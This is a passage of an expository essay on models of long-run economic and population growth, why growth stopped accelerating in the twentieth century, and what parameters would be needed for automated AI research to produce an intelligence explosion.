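Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes Kremer's ranking of regions by technology in 1500, just after Columbus restored contact. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and calendars, and then Australia, where people hunted and gathered. Tasmania, slightly smaller than Ireland, came fourth and lacked even Australian technologies such as the boomerang and bone needles. Flinders Island, the smallest region, lies between Tasmania and the mainland and came last; its inhabitants died out. Collins,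 in *More people, more ideas*, adds that population density also followed the order of land area, which suggests that larger regions had the technology to support more people on the same amount of land.

If size made no difference, the five regions would fall into exactly this order only 1 time in 120. But a larger landmass also has more climates and more species that people might domesticate, and either could have produced the same ranking.

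Tasmania may also show that population size matters for preserving old ideas as well as finding new ones. Its first settlers brought sophisticated toolmaking skills, but by the eighteenth century their descendants had much simpler tools. According to Discover's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich used a mathematical model in 2004 to attribute the decline to a population too small to maintain its skills. On this account, a small population could lose technology, which cannot happen in Kremer's equation.

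### Roodman's curve with chance built in

Kremer treated each interval between population estimates as having its own separate error. In reality a plague or an early invention affects everything that comes afterwards. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, therefore let chance act at every moment. Leaving out the exact form of the random part, his equation for world output, Y, is

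dY/dt = sY^(1+B) + δY + random shocks

The first term is growth through reinvestment, where s sets its scale and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. The second term is depreciation, with δ below zero. The growth exponent is 1 + B, so growth is exponential if B = 0. Kremer's simple model has B = 1.

Roodman fitted this model to estimates of output that rise from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The exponent is therefore about 1.55, and each doubling of output raised the growth rate by about 46%.

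He then simulated thousands of possible histories. Starting from 10,000 BCE, output reaches infinity by 1527 in half of them. In one sample of 20, it does so by 3000 BCE in one history and has still not done so by 5000 CE in others. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way, and the chance of never reaching infinity is about 1 in 10^69. These odds assume that the equation is right, so they do not measure how likely an explosion actually is.

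The date moves when Roodman changes the data:

| Data | B | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with older figures scaled down | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with older figures scaled up | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
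| Population since 10,000 BCE | about 0.5 | 2175 |

Changing the oldest figures by a factor of 2.7, as in the second and third rows, moves the date by only a few years, so errors that shift all the ancient figures in the same direction make little difference. Using population instead of output moves the date far more, because population growth has slowed so much since the 1960s.

Roodman also checked whether the model could have predicted the Industrial Revolution. He fitted it only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. In the same test, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, while the percentiles since 1990 were all low. If history were a smooth curve plus random shocks, high and low results would be mixed together. Three very high results in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke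 with the earlier pattern.

Recent growth also fits badly. On a smooth curve with Roodman's exponent and date, output would have been growing by 6.5% a year in 2019, but growth had averaged 3.7% a year since 2000.

Roodman gives capital a larger role than Kremer does, but technology still causes the acceleration. In one of his examples, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. If the first three double, output doubles. If technology doubles too, output quadruples, leaving four times as much to reinvest. Reinvestment then raises each input from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed constant, output would have grown only as fast as the other inputs.

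### A break around 1700

The 2025 re-examination of population, by Yakovenko, divides the record into phases. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE the population grew almost exponentially, at a rate that would double it in about 1,900 years. Growth then gradually sped up. Yakovenko fits both phases with one equation:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

The first term gives exponential growth, with T equal to 2,800 years. The second gives Kremer's kind of growth and matters little until the population is large. The two terms are equal at 390 million people, which the fitted curve reaches in 1191.

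This curve fits until about 1700 and then fails. If it had continued, the world would have about 800 million people today and the singularity would be in 3130. After 1693 Yakovenko needs new values for T and C, which make the population grow about four times as fast. The new curve becomes nearly hyperbolic and heads for infinity in 2030, a few years after von Foerster's date. So the best fit combines a gradual acceleration over thousands of years with a jump at the end of the seventeenth century.

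Yakovenko attributes the jump to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. As evidence, he shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000. That relation would also appear if population grew for other reasons and more people burned more fuel. Coal can also hardly explain a worldwide change in the 1690s, because even in Britain steam did not catch up with water power until 1830.

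Since 2000 the population has fallen below the hyperbolic curve. Under hyperbolic growth the time the population takes to grow keeps shrinking, and Yakovenko argues that it cannot become much shorter than a human life. He borrows a formula from physics for two lines that approach each other without crossing, which replaces the curve's rise to infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The formula fits past data well, but it makes the decline mirror the rise, and nothing about birth rates requires that. The population was already 8.06 billion in 2023, so growth of even 0.8% a year would have taken it past the predicted peak by 2026.

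### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) treats world output as a combination of parts that each grow at a constant rate, rather than as a single curve. A small, fast-growing part hardly affects the total at first, as with steam in Britain. As its share grows, the whole economy moves from one growth rate to another, even though each part's own rate stays the same. Suppose that 1% of an economy doubles every ten years and the rest doesn't grow. Total growth starts at 0.07% a year, reaches 3.5% after 66 years, when the two parts are equal, and then approaches 7%.

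In one version Hanson simply adds four exponentials together. In the version he prefers, he uses three and lets each new mode either replace the old one abruptly or blend with it slowly. He puts the growth of animal brains before them as a reference. The fitted doubling times are:

| Mode | Four exponentials added | Preferred version | Speed-up over the previous mode, preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
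| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 246 times |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | 58 years | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 144 times |

Farming takes over from hunting around 5000 BCE in both versions. The change is abrupt, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land. The change to industry is gradual. Hanson suggests this is because better farming freed workers for industry, and industry in turn improved farming.

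Both versions have an average error under 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. That comparison overstates the case for the modes, because each version has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has only two or three. With enough exponentials, a model can fit almost any accelerating series.

Hanson estimates how fast a next mode would grow by assuming that it would outpace industry by about as much as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by the three speed-ups in the table gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. These estimates agree closely, but one of the three cases is the growth of brains, which isn't economic growth. The four speed-ups in the other version give doubling times from under three weeks to four years.

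The date of the next transition is even less certain. If each mode lasts until output has doubled a certain number of times, the preferred version puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996, because output has already doubled more times under industry than it did under hunting or farming. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson tested both versions on data up to 1900. The four-exponential version forecast a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold rise in his data. The preferred version forecast only a 22-fold rise because it put the arrival of industry 40 years too late.

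In the preferred version, the industrial mode overtakes the older one in 2020, so the doubling time of world output should by then have been falling from about 15 years towards 6.3. Output actually took 19 years to double after 2000.

Hanson doesn't explain in detail what starts a mode. He suggests that some ways of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. He points to science as a possible seed of the industrial mode. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. If he is right, the seed was a way of spreading knowledge, and factories and machines came with it.

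### Garfinkel's objections and Roodman's reply

In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, reviewed the case for hyperbolic growth. He took its central claim to be that, until the twentieth century, the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the economy, and he concluded that the evidence did not support it. He objected, among other things, that the ancient data are too poor to show a gradual acceleration and that most of the statistical support comes from the Industrial Revolution.

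The objection about data is well supported. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reviews six sets of long-run population estimates and describes the method behind all of them as "educated guess-work". Kremer's table has 14 million people in 3000 BCE, while the curve that fits Yakovenko's data implies nearly 50 million. Growth sped up sharply after 5000 BCE in Kremer's figures but was nearly constant until 3000 BCE in Yakovenko's, so even the first great acceleration depends on which estimates one uses.

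Output figures rest on further assumptions. Roodman sets income per person at $400 a year in 10,000 BCE. He assumes that income rose and fell with population between the few dates for which the economic historian Angus Maddison estimated it. As a result, income in Roodman's series drops slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer.

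Hanson's growth modes are also open to doubt. His hunting mode rests on two prehistoric population estimates. The first, about 10,000 people 2 million years ago, comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of people alive today, and Roodman points out that many more people may have been alive then. The second, half a million, appears to contain an arithmetic mistake. Its stated assumptions give 9.65 million, which is more than the 4 million in Hanson's data for 10,000 BCE. With that correction, the estimates would no longer show the steady growth that the mode is meant to describe.

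Kremer anticipated part of this objection. Random errors make the relationship he reported harder to find, because a population estimate that is too low makes the next growth rate look too high. The greater danger is that historians filled gaps in the data using their own theory of history. Kremer thought his main source, if it had a theory, assumed that population grew in bursts after major inventions and then leveled off, which would make its estimates less likely to show a smooth curve.

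The objection about the Industrial Revolution is harder to answer. Suppose an economy grew by 0.1% a year until 1800 and by 2% afterwards, for reasons unrelated to its size. It would be larger in the fast period, so a regression would show growth rising with size. Garfinkel argued that Kremer's main results show little more than the well-known fact that population growth has increased.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel was testing too narrow a claim. A growth rate proportional to size means a B of exactly 1, which Roodman's own estimate of 0.55 already rules out, but a singularity needs only a B above 0. He also objected that critics rarely state their alternatives precisely enough to test. Anyone can draw a curve through the data and call the gaps noise. A proper test is to check whether the gaps look random, which Kremer had at least tried to do.

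He is right about the mathematics, and it removes one objection to the hyperbolic account, that growth was never proportional to size. But the two constant rates in the example would also produce a B above 0, so a positive B doesn't show that size caused the acceleration. Testing that requires evidence from within each era, where the data are weakest.

Roodman and Garfinkel disagreed less about jumps than their starting points suggest. Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that those episodes may all be over. Garfinkel considered Hanson's exponentials the neatest alternative to a smooth curve, but thought it more likely that growth within each era was messy and had a rough upper limit. Others in the discussion wondered how anyone could choose between so many possible accounts of the last 10,000 years.

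Jumps don't exclude a singularity either. Roodman points out that a series of ever-faster growth modes would produce one. If the next mode doubled output every two weeks and lasted eight doublings, it would end in about four months. A mode 150 times faster would then take less than a day. If each later mode sped up by the same factor, the total time would stay finite however many modes followed.

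Much of the argument for taking faster growth seriously does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that nobody disputes that the modern phase is much shorter and much faster than what came before, whether it came from continuous acceleration or a new mode. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes an "ignorance perspective", which assigns some probability to explosive growth because growth has risen before and no one fully understands why. This is a reason not to rule out an explosion, but it gives no basis for predicting a date, and it is equally a reason not to rule out a slowdown.

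### What better data could decide

The years between 1 CE and 1700 would be the most useful to measure well, because they come after farming had spread and before industry. World population grew about 3.6-fold in that time. The growth rate should have roughly doubled with Roodman's exponent, more than tripled in Kremer's simple model, and stayed near 0.08% a year in Hanson's farming mode. If each era followed an S-shaped curve, growth should have slowed before industry sped it up again.

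Kremer's population figures average 0.075% growth a year over the whole period, almost exactly Hanson's rate. But Hanson fitted his model to largely the same figures, and the average combines a slow first millennium with a faster second one. Growth in single centuries ranged from slightly below zero to about 0.2%, so a gradual doubling is hard to see. Good estimates for China and India would help most, since so much of the world's population lived there. Wage and price records have already made such estimates possible for France, where Roodman's series draws on the accounts of building work at Chartres Cathedral.

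For earlier periods, archaeologists can count radiocarbon-dated remains instead of relying on guesses about population. Roodman highlighted Garfinkel's use of this research, which suggests that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions at different times. That supports jumps at the regional level, although many local jumps could still add up to a smooth curve for the world. Older remains are also more likely to have decayed or washed away, so the counts make early growth look faster than it was.

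Studying regions separately would also allow a stronger version of Kremer's island test, which ranked five places in a single year. Economists could test whether growth in the Americas accelerated as the population there rose, without any help from Eurasia. A longer series from the Americas would be the closest thing to a second, independent history, but Roodman decided that the figures from before 1500 were too few and too uncertain.

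## Why did growth stop speeding up in the twentieth century?

In the series that Coefficient Giving uses, annual growth in world output first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than 6,000 years and the second took about 500, but there has not been a third in the century since.

### Three breaks

Three changes lie behind the end of acceleration, and the first came about 70 years before the other two:

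| What changed | When | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person stopped rising in the richest economies | About 1900 | US growth was 1.81% a year in 1880–1929 and 1.75% in 1929–87 |
| World population growth began to fall | 1968 | It peaked at 2.1% a year and has since halved |
| Productivity growth slowed in rich countries | About 1973 | US total factor productivity grew by about 2% a year in the early 1950s and 0.5% after 2010 |

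The first row covers the technological frontier, the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest incomes. Britain led until about 1900, and growth in its output per hour rose from 0.25% a year in the early eighteenth century to about 2% in 1856–73. The United States then took the lead, and its growth rate hardly changed. If an economist in 1929 had fitted a steady trend to US income per person since 1880 and extended it to 1987, the forecast would have been only about 5% too high (Jones 1995, *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*).

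Growth varies so much from year to year that this steadiness is less certain than it looks. When Jones compared 1880–1929 with 1950–87, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the growth rate ran from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88, so a doubling of the rate is consistent with the data.

The dates matter because an explanation that fits one break may come 70 years too late for another.

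### Richer families had fewer children

The demographic transition is the fall in birth rates that follows a fall in death rates as countries grow richer. Coefficient Giving dates it to about 1880 and argues that it broke the feedback loop in Kremer's model, in which better technology fed more people, who then had more ideas. Output still paid for machines and research after 1880, but it no longer produced more people. Capital and technology alone did not have increasing returns, so growth stopped accelerating.

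The timing fits the frontier economies well. A single mechanism also explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed, which is an advantage over theories that address only the twentieth century.

However, world population still grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 5.3 billion in 1990. In Kremer's simplest model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, so that rate should have more than tripled over those 90 years, regardless of why the population grew.

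The number of researchers rose even faster. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) estimates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of US growth since 1950. It attributes the rest to longer schooling, better allocation of workers and other resources, and a rising share of people worldwide who did research. The demographic transition removed one source of acceleration, but something else must have offset the increase in researchers.

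### Ideas got harder to find

In Romer's 1990 model, more researchers mean permanently faster growth. Jones tested this kind of prediction in his 1995 article on time series. If US growth shows no lasting change, then neither should anything that permanently raises growth, unless something else cancelled its effect. The number of scientists and engineers grew exponentially while the economy's growth rate stayed flat, so the prediction fails badly.

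Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, changed Romer's model to fit the evidence. Economists now often write the revised equation, called the ideas production function, as

dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ

Here A is technology, E is research effort, λ measures the returns to more effort, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Romer assumed that β is 0. Dividing both sides by A gives technology's percentage growth rate, E^λ/A^β. If β is above 0, every advance reduces the growth that a given number of researchers can produce. Growth stays steady only if effort keeps rising, at the rate that satisfies

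growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth of research effort

Research effort can grow faster than the population for a while, as a larger share of people become researchers, but not forever. Long-run growth in this model therefore depends on population growth.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how quickly research productivity has fallen. They defined it as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the pay of highly educated workers. Across the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Slower growth accounts for less than a factor of 2 in that fall, and the rest comes from the increase in research effort, which did not produce faster growth.

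The national total could mislead, because if researchers had spread out over more products, the number working on each might have stayed the same. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied individual technologies and firms. The table gives a range where they counted research spending in two ways. Research productivity in cotton rose on one of these counts, so it never halved.

| Case | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Years to halve | β |
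|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 7–11 | 4.5–7.2 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 11–21 | 3.7–6.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | 21 or never | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | – |
| Sales of 469 US firms | Three decades | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |

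For the US economy, the figures imply that research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth steady. The parameter β measures how much research productivity falls with each 1% improvement in the technology. Research productivity for chips fell quickly, but their β is low because the number of transistors on a chip grew by 35% a year.

If research effort is constant, technology has a growth exponent of 1 − β, which is 0.8 for chips and −2.4 for the whole economy. With an exponent of −2.4, productivity growth of 1.5% a year would halve in about 20 years. If research effort instead grew by 1% a year, in line with population, it would support productivity growth of only 0.3% a year, assuming λ is 1, as Bloom and colleagues do.

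Patent records complicate this account. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that the number of patents per unit of research input had risen. Patents were still about as closely associated with productivity growth as before, but firms with similar patenting grew less than they had before. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. Patent counts can't settle whether ideas have become harder to find, though, because firms may file more patents for smaller advances.

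Ideas presumably got harder to find before 1900 too, when growth was accelerating, so this difficulty alone doesn't explain why the acceleration stopped. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* points out that growth depends on the balance between how hard research is and how much effort people put into it. In Kremer's example, a 1% improvement in technology supported 3% more people. If research effort rose in proportion to population and λ was 1, growth would have accelerated as long as β was below 3. If population doesn't respond to technology in this way, growth can't accelerate with any β above 0 unless research effort grows for some other reason.

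The growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the demographic transition therefore explain more together than either does alone. But the modern β of 3.4 is slightly too high for even Kremer's loop to speed up growth, so either new ideas used to become harder to find at a slower rate, or land limited population less than his example assumes.

### Growth may never have been exponential

In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) finds that US total factor productivity has risen since 1947 by a fixed amount each year, equal to 2.45% of its 1947 level. The growth rate therefore falls over time, from about 2.5% at the start to half that after 40 years and 1% after 60. On this view, US productivity did not slow down after 1973, and economists saw a slowdown because they expected a constant percentage growth rate.

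When productivity grows additively, its exponent is 0. Income per person has a higher exponent because firms add capital as productivity rises. Once capital has adjusted, this exponent equals capital's share of income, about 0.3. Income per person then rises by a larger amount each year, but its percentage growth rate falls.

Philippon tested the idea by fitting an additive and an exponential model to data for 1947–83 and using each to forecast productivity up to 2019. The additive forecast was much more accurate. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, began with 90% confidence in the exponential model and updated it as the US data came in. By the end of the series in 2022, they had shifted almost all their confidence to the additive model.

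Philippon also uses a thought experiment to show how strong the feedback is under exponential growth. If the US productivity boom of the 1930s had happened 20 years earlier, productivity would now be 58% higher under exponential growth, because every later gain would have built on a larger base. Under additive growth it would be 10% higher, which he finds far more plausible.

The weakness of this account is that the yearly step has changed size. It roughly quadrupled in Britain around 1830 and more than tripled in the United States around 1933. Philippon links these changes to industrial revolutions and the spread of electricity, but his model can't predict them, and they account for most of the long-run acceleration. The result resembles Hanson's growth modes, except that growth within each mode is linear instead of exponential.

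Additive growth also describes the pattern without explaining it. The number of researchers has grown greatly since the 1930s, but the yearly increase they produce has stayed roughly the same. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon acknowledge that their model doesn't explain why.

### The great inventions happen only once

The economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that a few inventions of the late nineteenth century, such as electric power and the internal combustion engine, transformed life in ways that later ones could not match. These inventions brought changes that could happen only once, such as the replacement of horses with motor vehicles in cities.

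These inventions took decades to spread. Philippon cites Gordon's finding that much of the progress came between 1928 and 1950, as engineers perfected propeller aircraft and factories gained more powerful machinery. This timing fits both the larger productivity steps after about 1933 and the slowdown after 1973, when most American homes and factories already had the new technologies. Gordon regards the faster productivity growth of 1996–2004 as a temporary exception, and Bloom and colleagues report his view that growth will at best return to its 1973–96 rate.

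Gordon's account is much less helpful for explaining the break around 1900. Electricity and the internal combustion engine were just beginning to spread then, so an economy using up its great inventions should have slowed later, as the US economy did. The account also relies on hindsight, because nobody can count the great inventions that remain. An observer in 1700 could have thought that the most important ones were already in use.

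### Did politics hold growth back?

Land's theory suggests that growth stopped speeding up because governments and other institutions restrained a feedback loop that would otherwise have kept accelerating. He calls such restraints "retardations". Critics of regulation blame environmental and safety rules, which multiplied in the 1960s and 1970s, and note that energy use per person in the United States stopped rising in the 1970s after a long climb.

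Differences between countries offer some support. Philippon's figures below show the average yearly rise in total factor productivity, as a percentage of the US level in 1947:

| Economy | 1947–90 | 1991–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Denmark | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Sweden | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Euro area | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Japan | 2.9 | 1.2 |

All these economies could draw on the same inventions, so a worldwide shortage of ideas can't explain why the euro area and Japan fell behind. Some of their slowdown was the natural end of catching up with the United States, but Philippon thinks the slowdown was too large for that to be the only cause. Policy is a plausible cause, though the figures don't identify which policies mattered.

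The dates count against restraint as a general explanation. Frontier growth stopped accelerating around 1900, so rules from the 1960s can't have been the cause. Energy use also flattened too late, and it may have done so because of slower growth or higher fuel prices.

Governments also removed some restraints. Jones notes that after the Second World War many rich countries opened up to trade, invested more of their output and educated people for longer, yet their growth rates showed little or no lasting increase. Land could reply that taxes and regulation grew at the same time and cancelled the gains. That is possible, but Jones says it would take an "astonishing coincidence" for the two effects to balance so closely for decades in the United States.

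### Capital kept accumulating

Capital accumulation continued after growth stopped accelerating. Jones found that, since 1950, investment in durable equipment had risen as a share of output in most of the rich countries he studied. If accumulation alone could sustain growth, as in the AK model, this increase should have permanently raised the growth rate. He estimated that a lasting rise in the investment rate speeds up growth for only eight to ten years, which is closer to what the Solow model predicts.

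Higher output thus continued to add to capital but no longer led to faster population growth. This suggests that the earlier acceleration depended on a growing number of people, whose ideas kept returns to capital from falling. The inference isn't conclusive, because ideas may also have become harder to find at about the same time, and we can't observe what would have happened if birth rates had stayed high.

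One good reply in defense of the capital-feedback account is that capitalist economies developed another way to turn output into researchers. Companies and governments spent part of their growing income on laboratories and universities, and research effort rose much faster than population. This is an economic feedback loop, but it kept growth roughly steady rather than accelerating it.

The other reply is that machines were already doing more of the work of raising productivity. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that better machines drove most past growth in US total factor productivity. In individual tasks, the productivity of capital grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. On this view, the feedback loop was incomplete because capital had not yet replaced people in some tasks, and those tasks slowed it down.

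That finding shows where the improvements appeared, but not who invented them, and people designed the better machines. Accepting the reply also means giving up part of Land's thesis. If the loop can't accelerate until machines take over research, then twentieth-century capitalism was not yet a runaway process, and his claim about the present becomes a forecast.

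## What would have to be true for an intelligence explosion?

In Kremer's model of history, better technology fed more people, who then had more ideas. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it in another form. If an advance halves the computing power each AI system needs, the same chips can run twice as many systems, and if those systems do research, better software means more researchers. Progress would run away only if the extra researchers outpaced the growing difficulty of research and developers put each advance to use quickly.

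### The step missing from Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. He wrote, in a passage Ord quotes, that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

The conclusion also needs a premise about the size of each improvement. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, the next improvement is 2.5%, and so on forever. Every machine designs a better one, yet none is more than about 21% better than the first. Self-improvement levels off because each gain is too small to produce another of the same size.

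In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument and added what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this thesis. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his critique, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains on problems such as chess, Go and weather prediction.

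For chess, at least, that evidence depends on the scale. Ord points out that Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. If a program's rating rises by the same amount every year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow by the same factor every year, so its progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other. A testable version of Good's argument needs a quantity with a definite effect on research, such as the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run.

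### AI in the ideas production function

The ideas production function, dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ, can supply that version. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing power a system of given ability needs. Once AI does all the research, the research effort E that a fixed stock of chips provides is proportional to A, so E = kA. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = k^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent is 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β, which means the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent would be 1 − β. Automation adds λ to it because each advance also enlarges the workforce.

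If better software makes AI systems cleverer instead of cheaper to run, the same equation holds only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call that assumption potentially questionable in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the fullest recent case that an explosion is possible. They come from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

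Their central values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The growth exponent is also 1.39, by coincidence. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They start from an estimate that software improvements now double the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. The next three doublings would take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The formula reaches infinity roughly two months later, though Chan and colleagues accept that it must break down before then.

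They also estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. On research tasks that would take a person a working day, models used about 500,000 tokens per task. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be perhaps ten times higher or lower. This assumes that expert AI systems would cost no more to run than today's.

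### Where the estimates come from

The values of λ and β come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) and are averages over three subfields of AI. The table also includes an earlier estimate for chess programs, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes in a comparison of published figures. The ranges are 90% intervals, except for chess, which has a 95% interval.

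| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Reinforcement learning | Above 1 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

If software quality and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting published papers in each subfield. They had only an average rate of improvement for quality, so they had to assume constant progress. Chess has much better data because programs have had ratings for decades. It is also the only field in the table with a central estimate of r below 1.

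Paper counts miss ideas from outside the field. Language models, for example, use residual connections, which draw heavily on work in computer vision. If these outside contributions grew more slowly than the papers in the count, the true r is higher than the estimate. Other errors push the estimate up. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period, and some software improvements help mainly in very large training runs, so some gains attributed to software may have required more chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that most measured software progress may come from better training data instead of better algorithms.

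The estimate of λ looks too high. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, although larger teams normally duplicate some of their work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either number. But the speed of an explosion depends on the difference λ − β as well as the ratio. If λ were 1 and the ratio were still 1.39, a tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17.

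Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculated how uncertainty in r affects the date. Their illustrative distribution, chosen to match the computer vision interval, gives a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median time to infinity is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years. The average wait is infinite, because values of r just above 1 produce extremely long delays. These odds assume that the interval is correct, so all of its weaknesses apply to them too.

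### Chips for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, which need the same scarce chips that AI systems run on. If labour can't easily replace experiments, millions of extra researchers will spend most of their time waiting for results.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power is 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold, at first fitting a year's progress into 12 days. Once the effective workforce stopped growing, the growth exponent would fall back to 1 − β, and progress would slow as ideas got harder to find.

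Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their two models gave opposite answers. In one, labour substitutes easily for computing power. In the other, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the two are strong complements. In the second model, better algorithms reduce the computing power a given experiment needs, but they also let companies train more advanced systems, so an experiment at the frontier still takes as large a share of the chips as before.

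An elasticity of exactly 1 is an intermediate case. Research output then depends on λ/β multiplied by labour's share of the research input, because only labour grows. Ho and Whitfill estimate computing power's share at about two-thirds, based partly on OpenAI's 2024 budget of $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries. That leaves about one-third for labour, so r would have to exceed about 3 for an explosion. None of their central estimates is that high.

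This friction alone could overturn the case for an explosion, and there is little evidence about it. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs to large ones, and that AI might improve those extrapolations. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. This experiment would be a far more direct test than company histories.

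### How many researchers can work at once?

Taken literally, the ideas production function also allows a sudden jump in the rate of progress. If a company replaced 2,000 human researchers with 20 million AI systems of equal ability, and λ were 1.40, its progress would immediately become about 400,000 times faster. The 17-month calculation leaves out this jump.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why the jump is implausible. A second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, since two teams that write the same paper produce only one idea. Some tasks also have to wait for others. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements,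 install them and test them over several rounds.

AI research has the same problem. Some calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs but don't necessarily shorten each run. AI researchers must also avoid duplicating one another's work. Copies of one model are easy to brief, since they can start with the same knowledge and share their logs, but they tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

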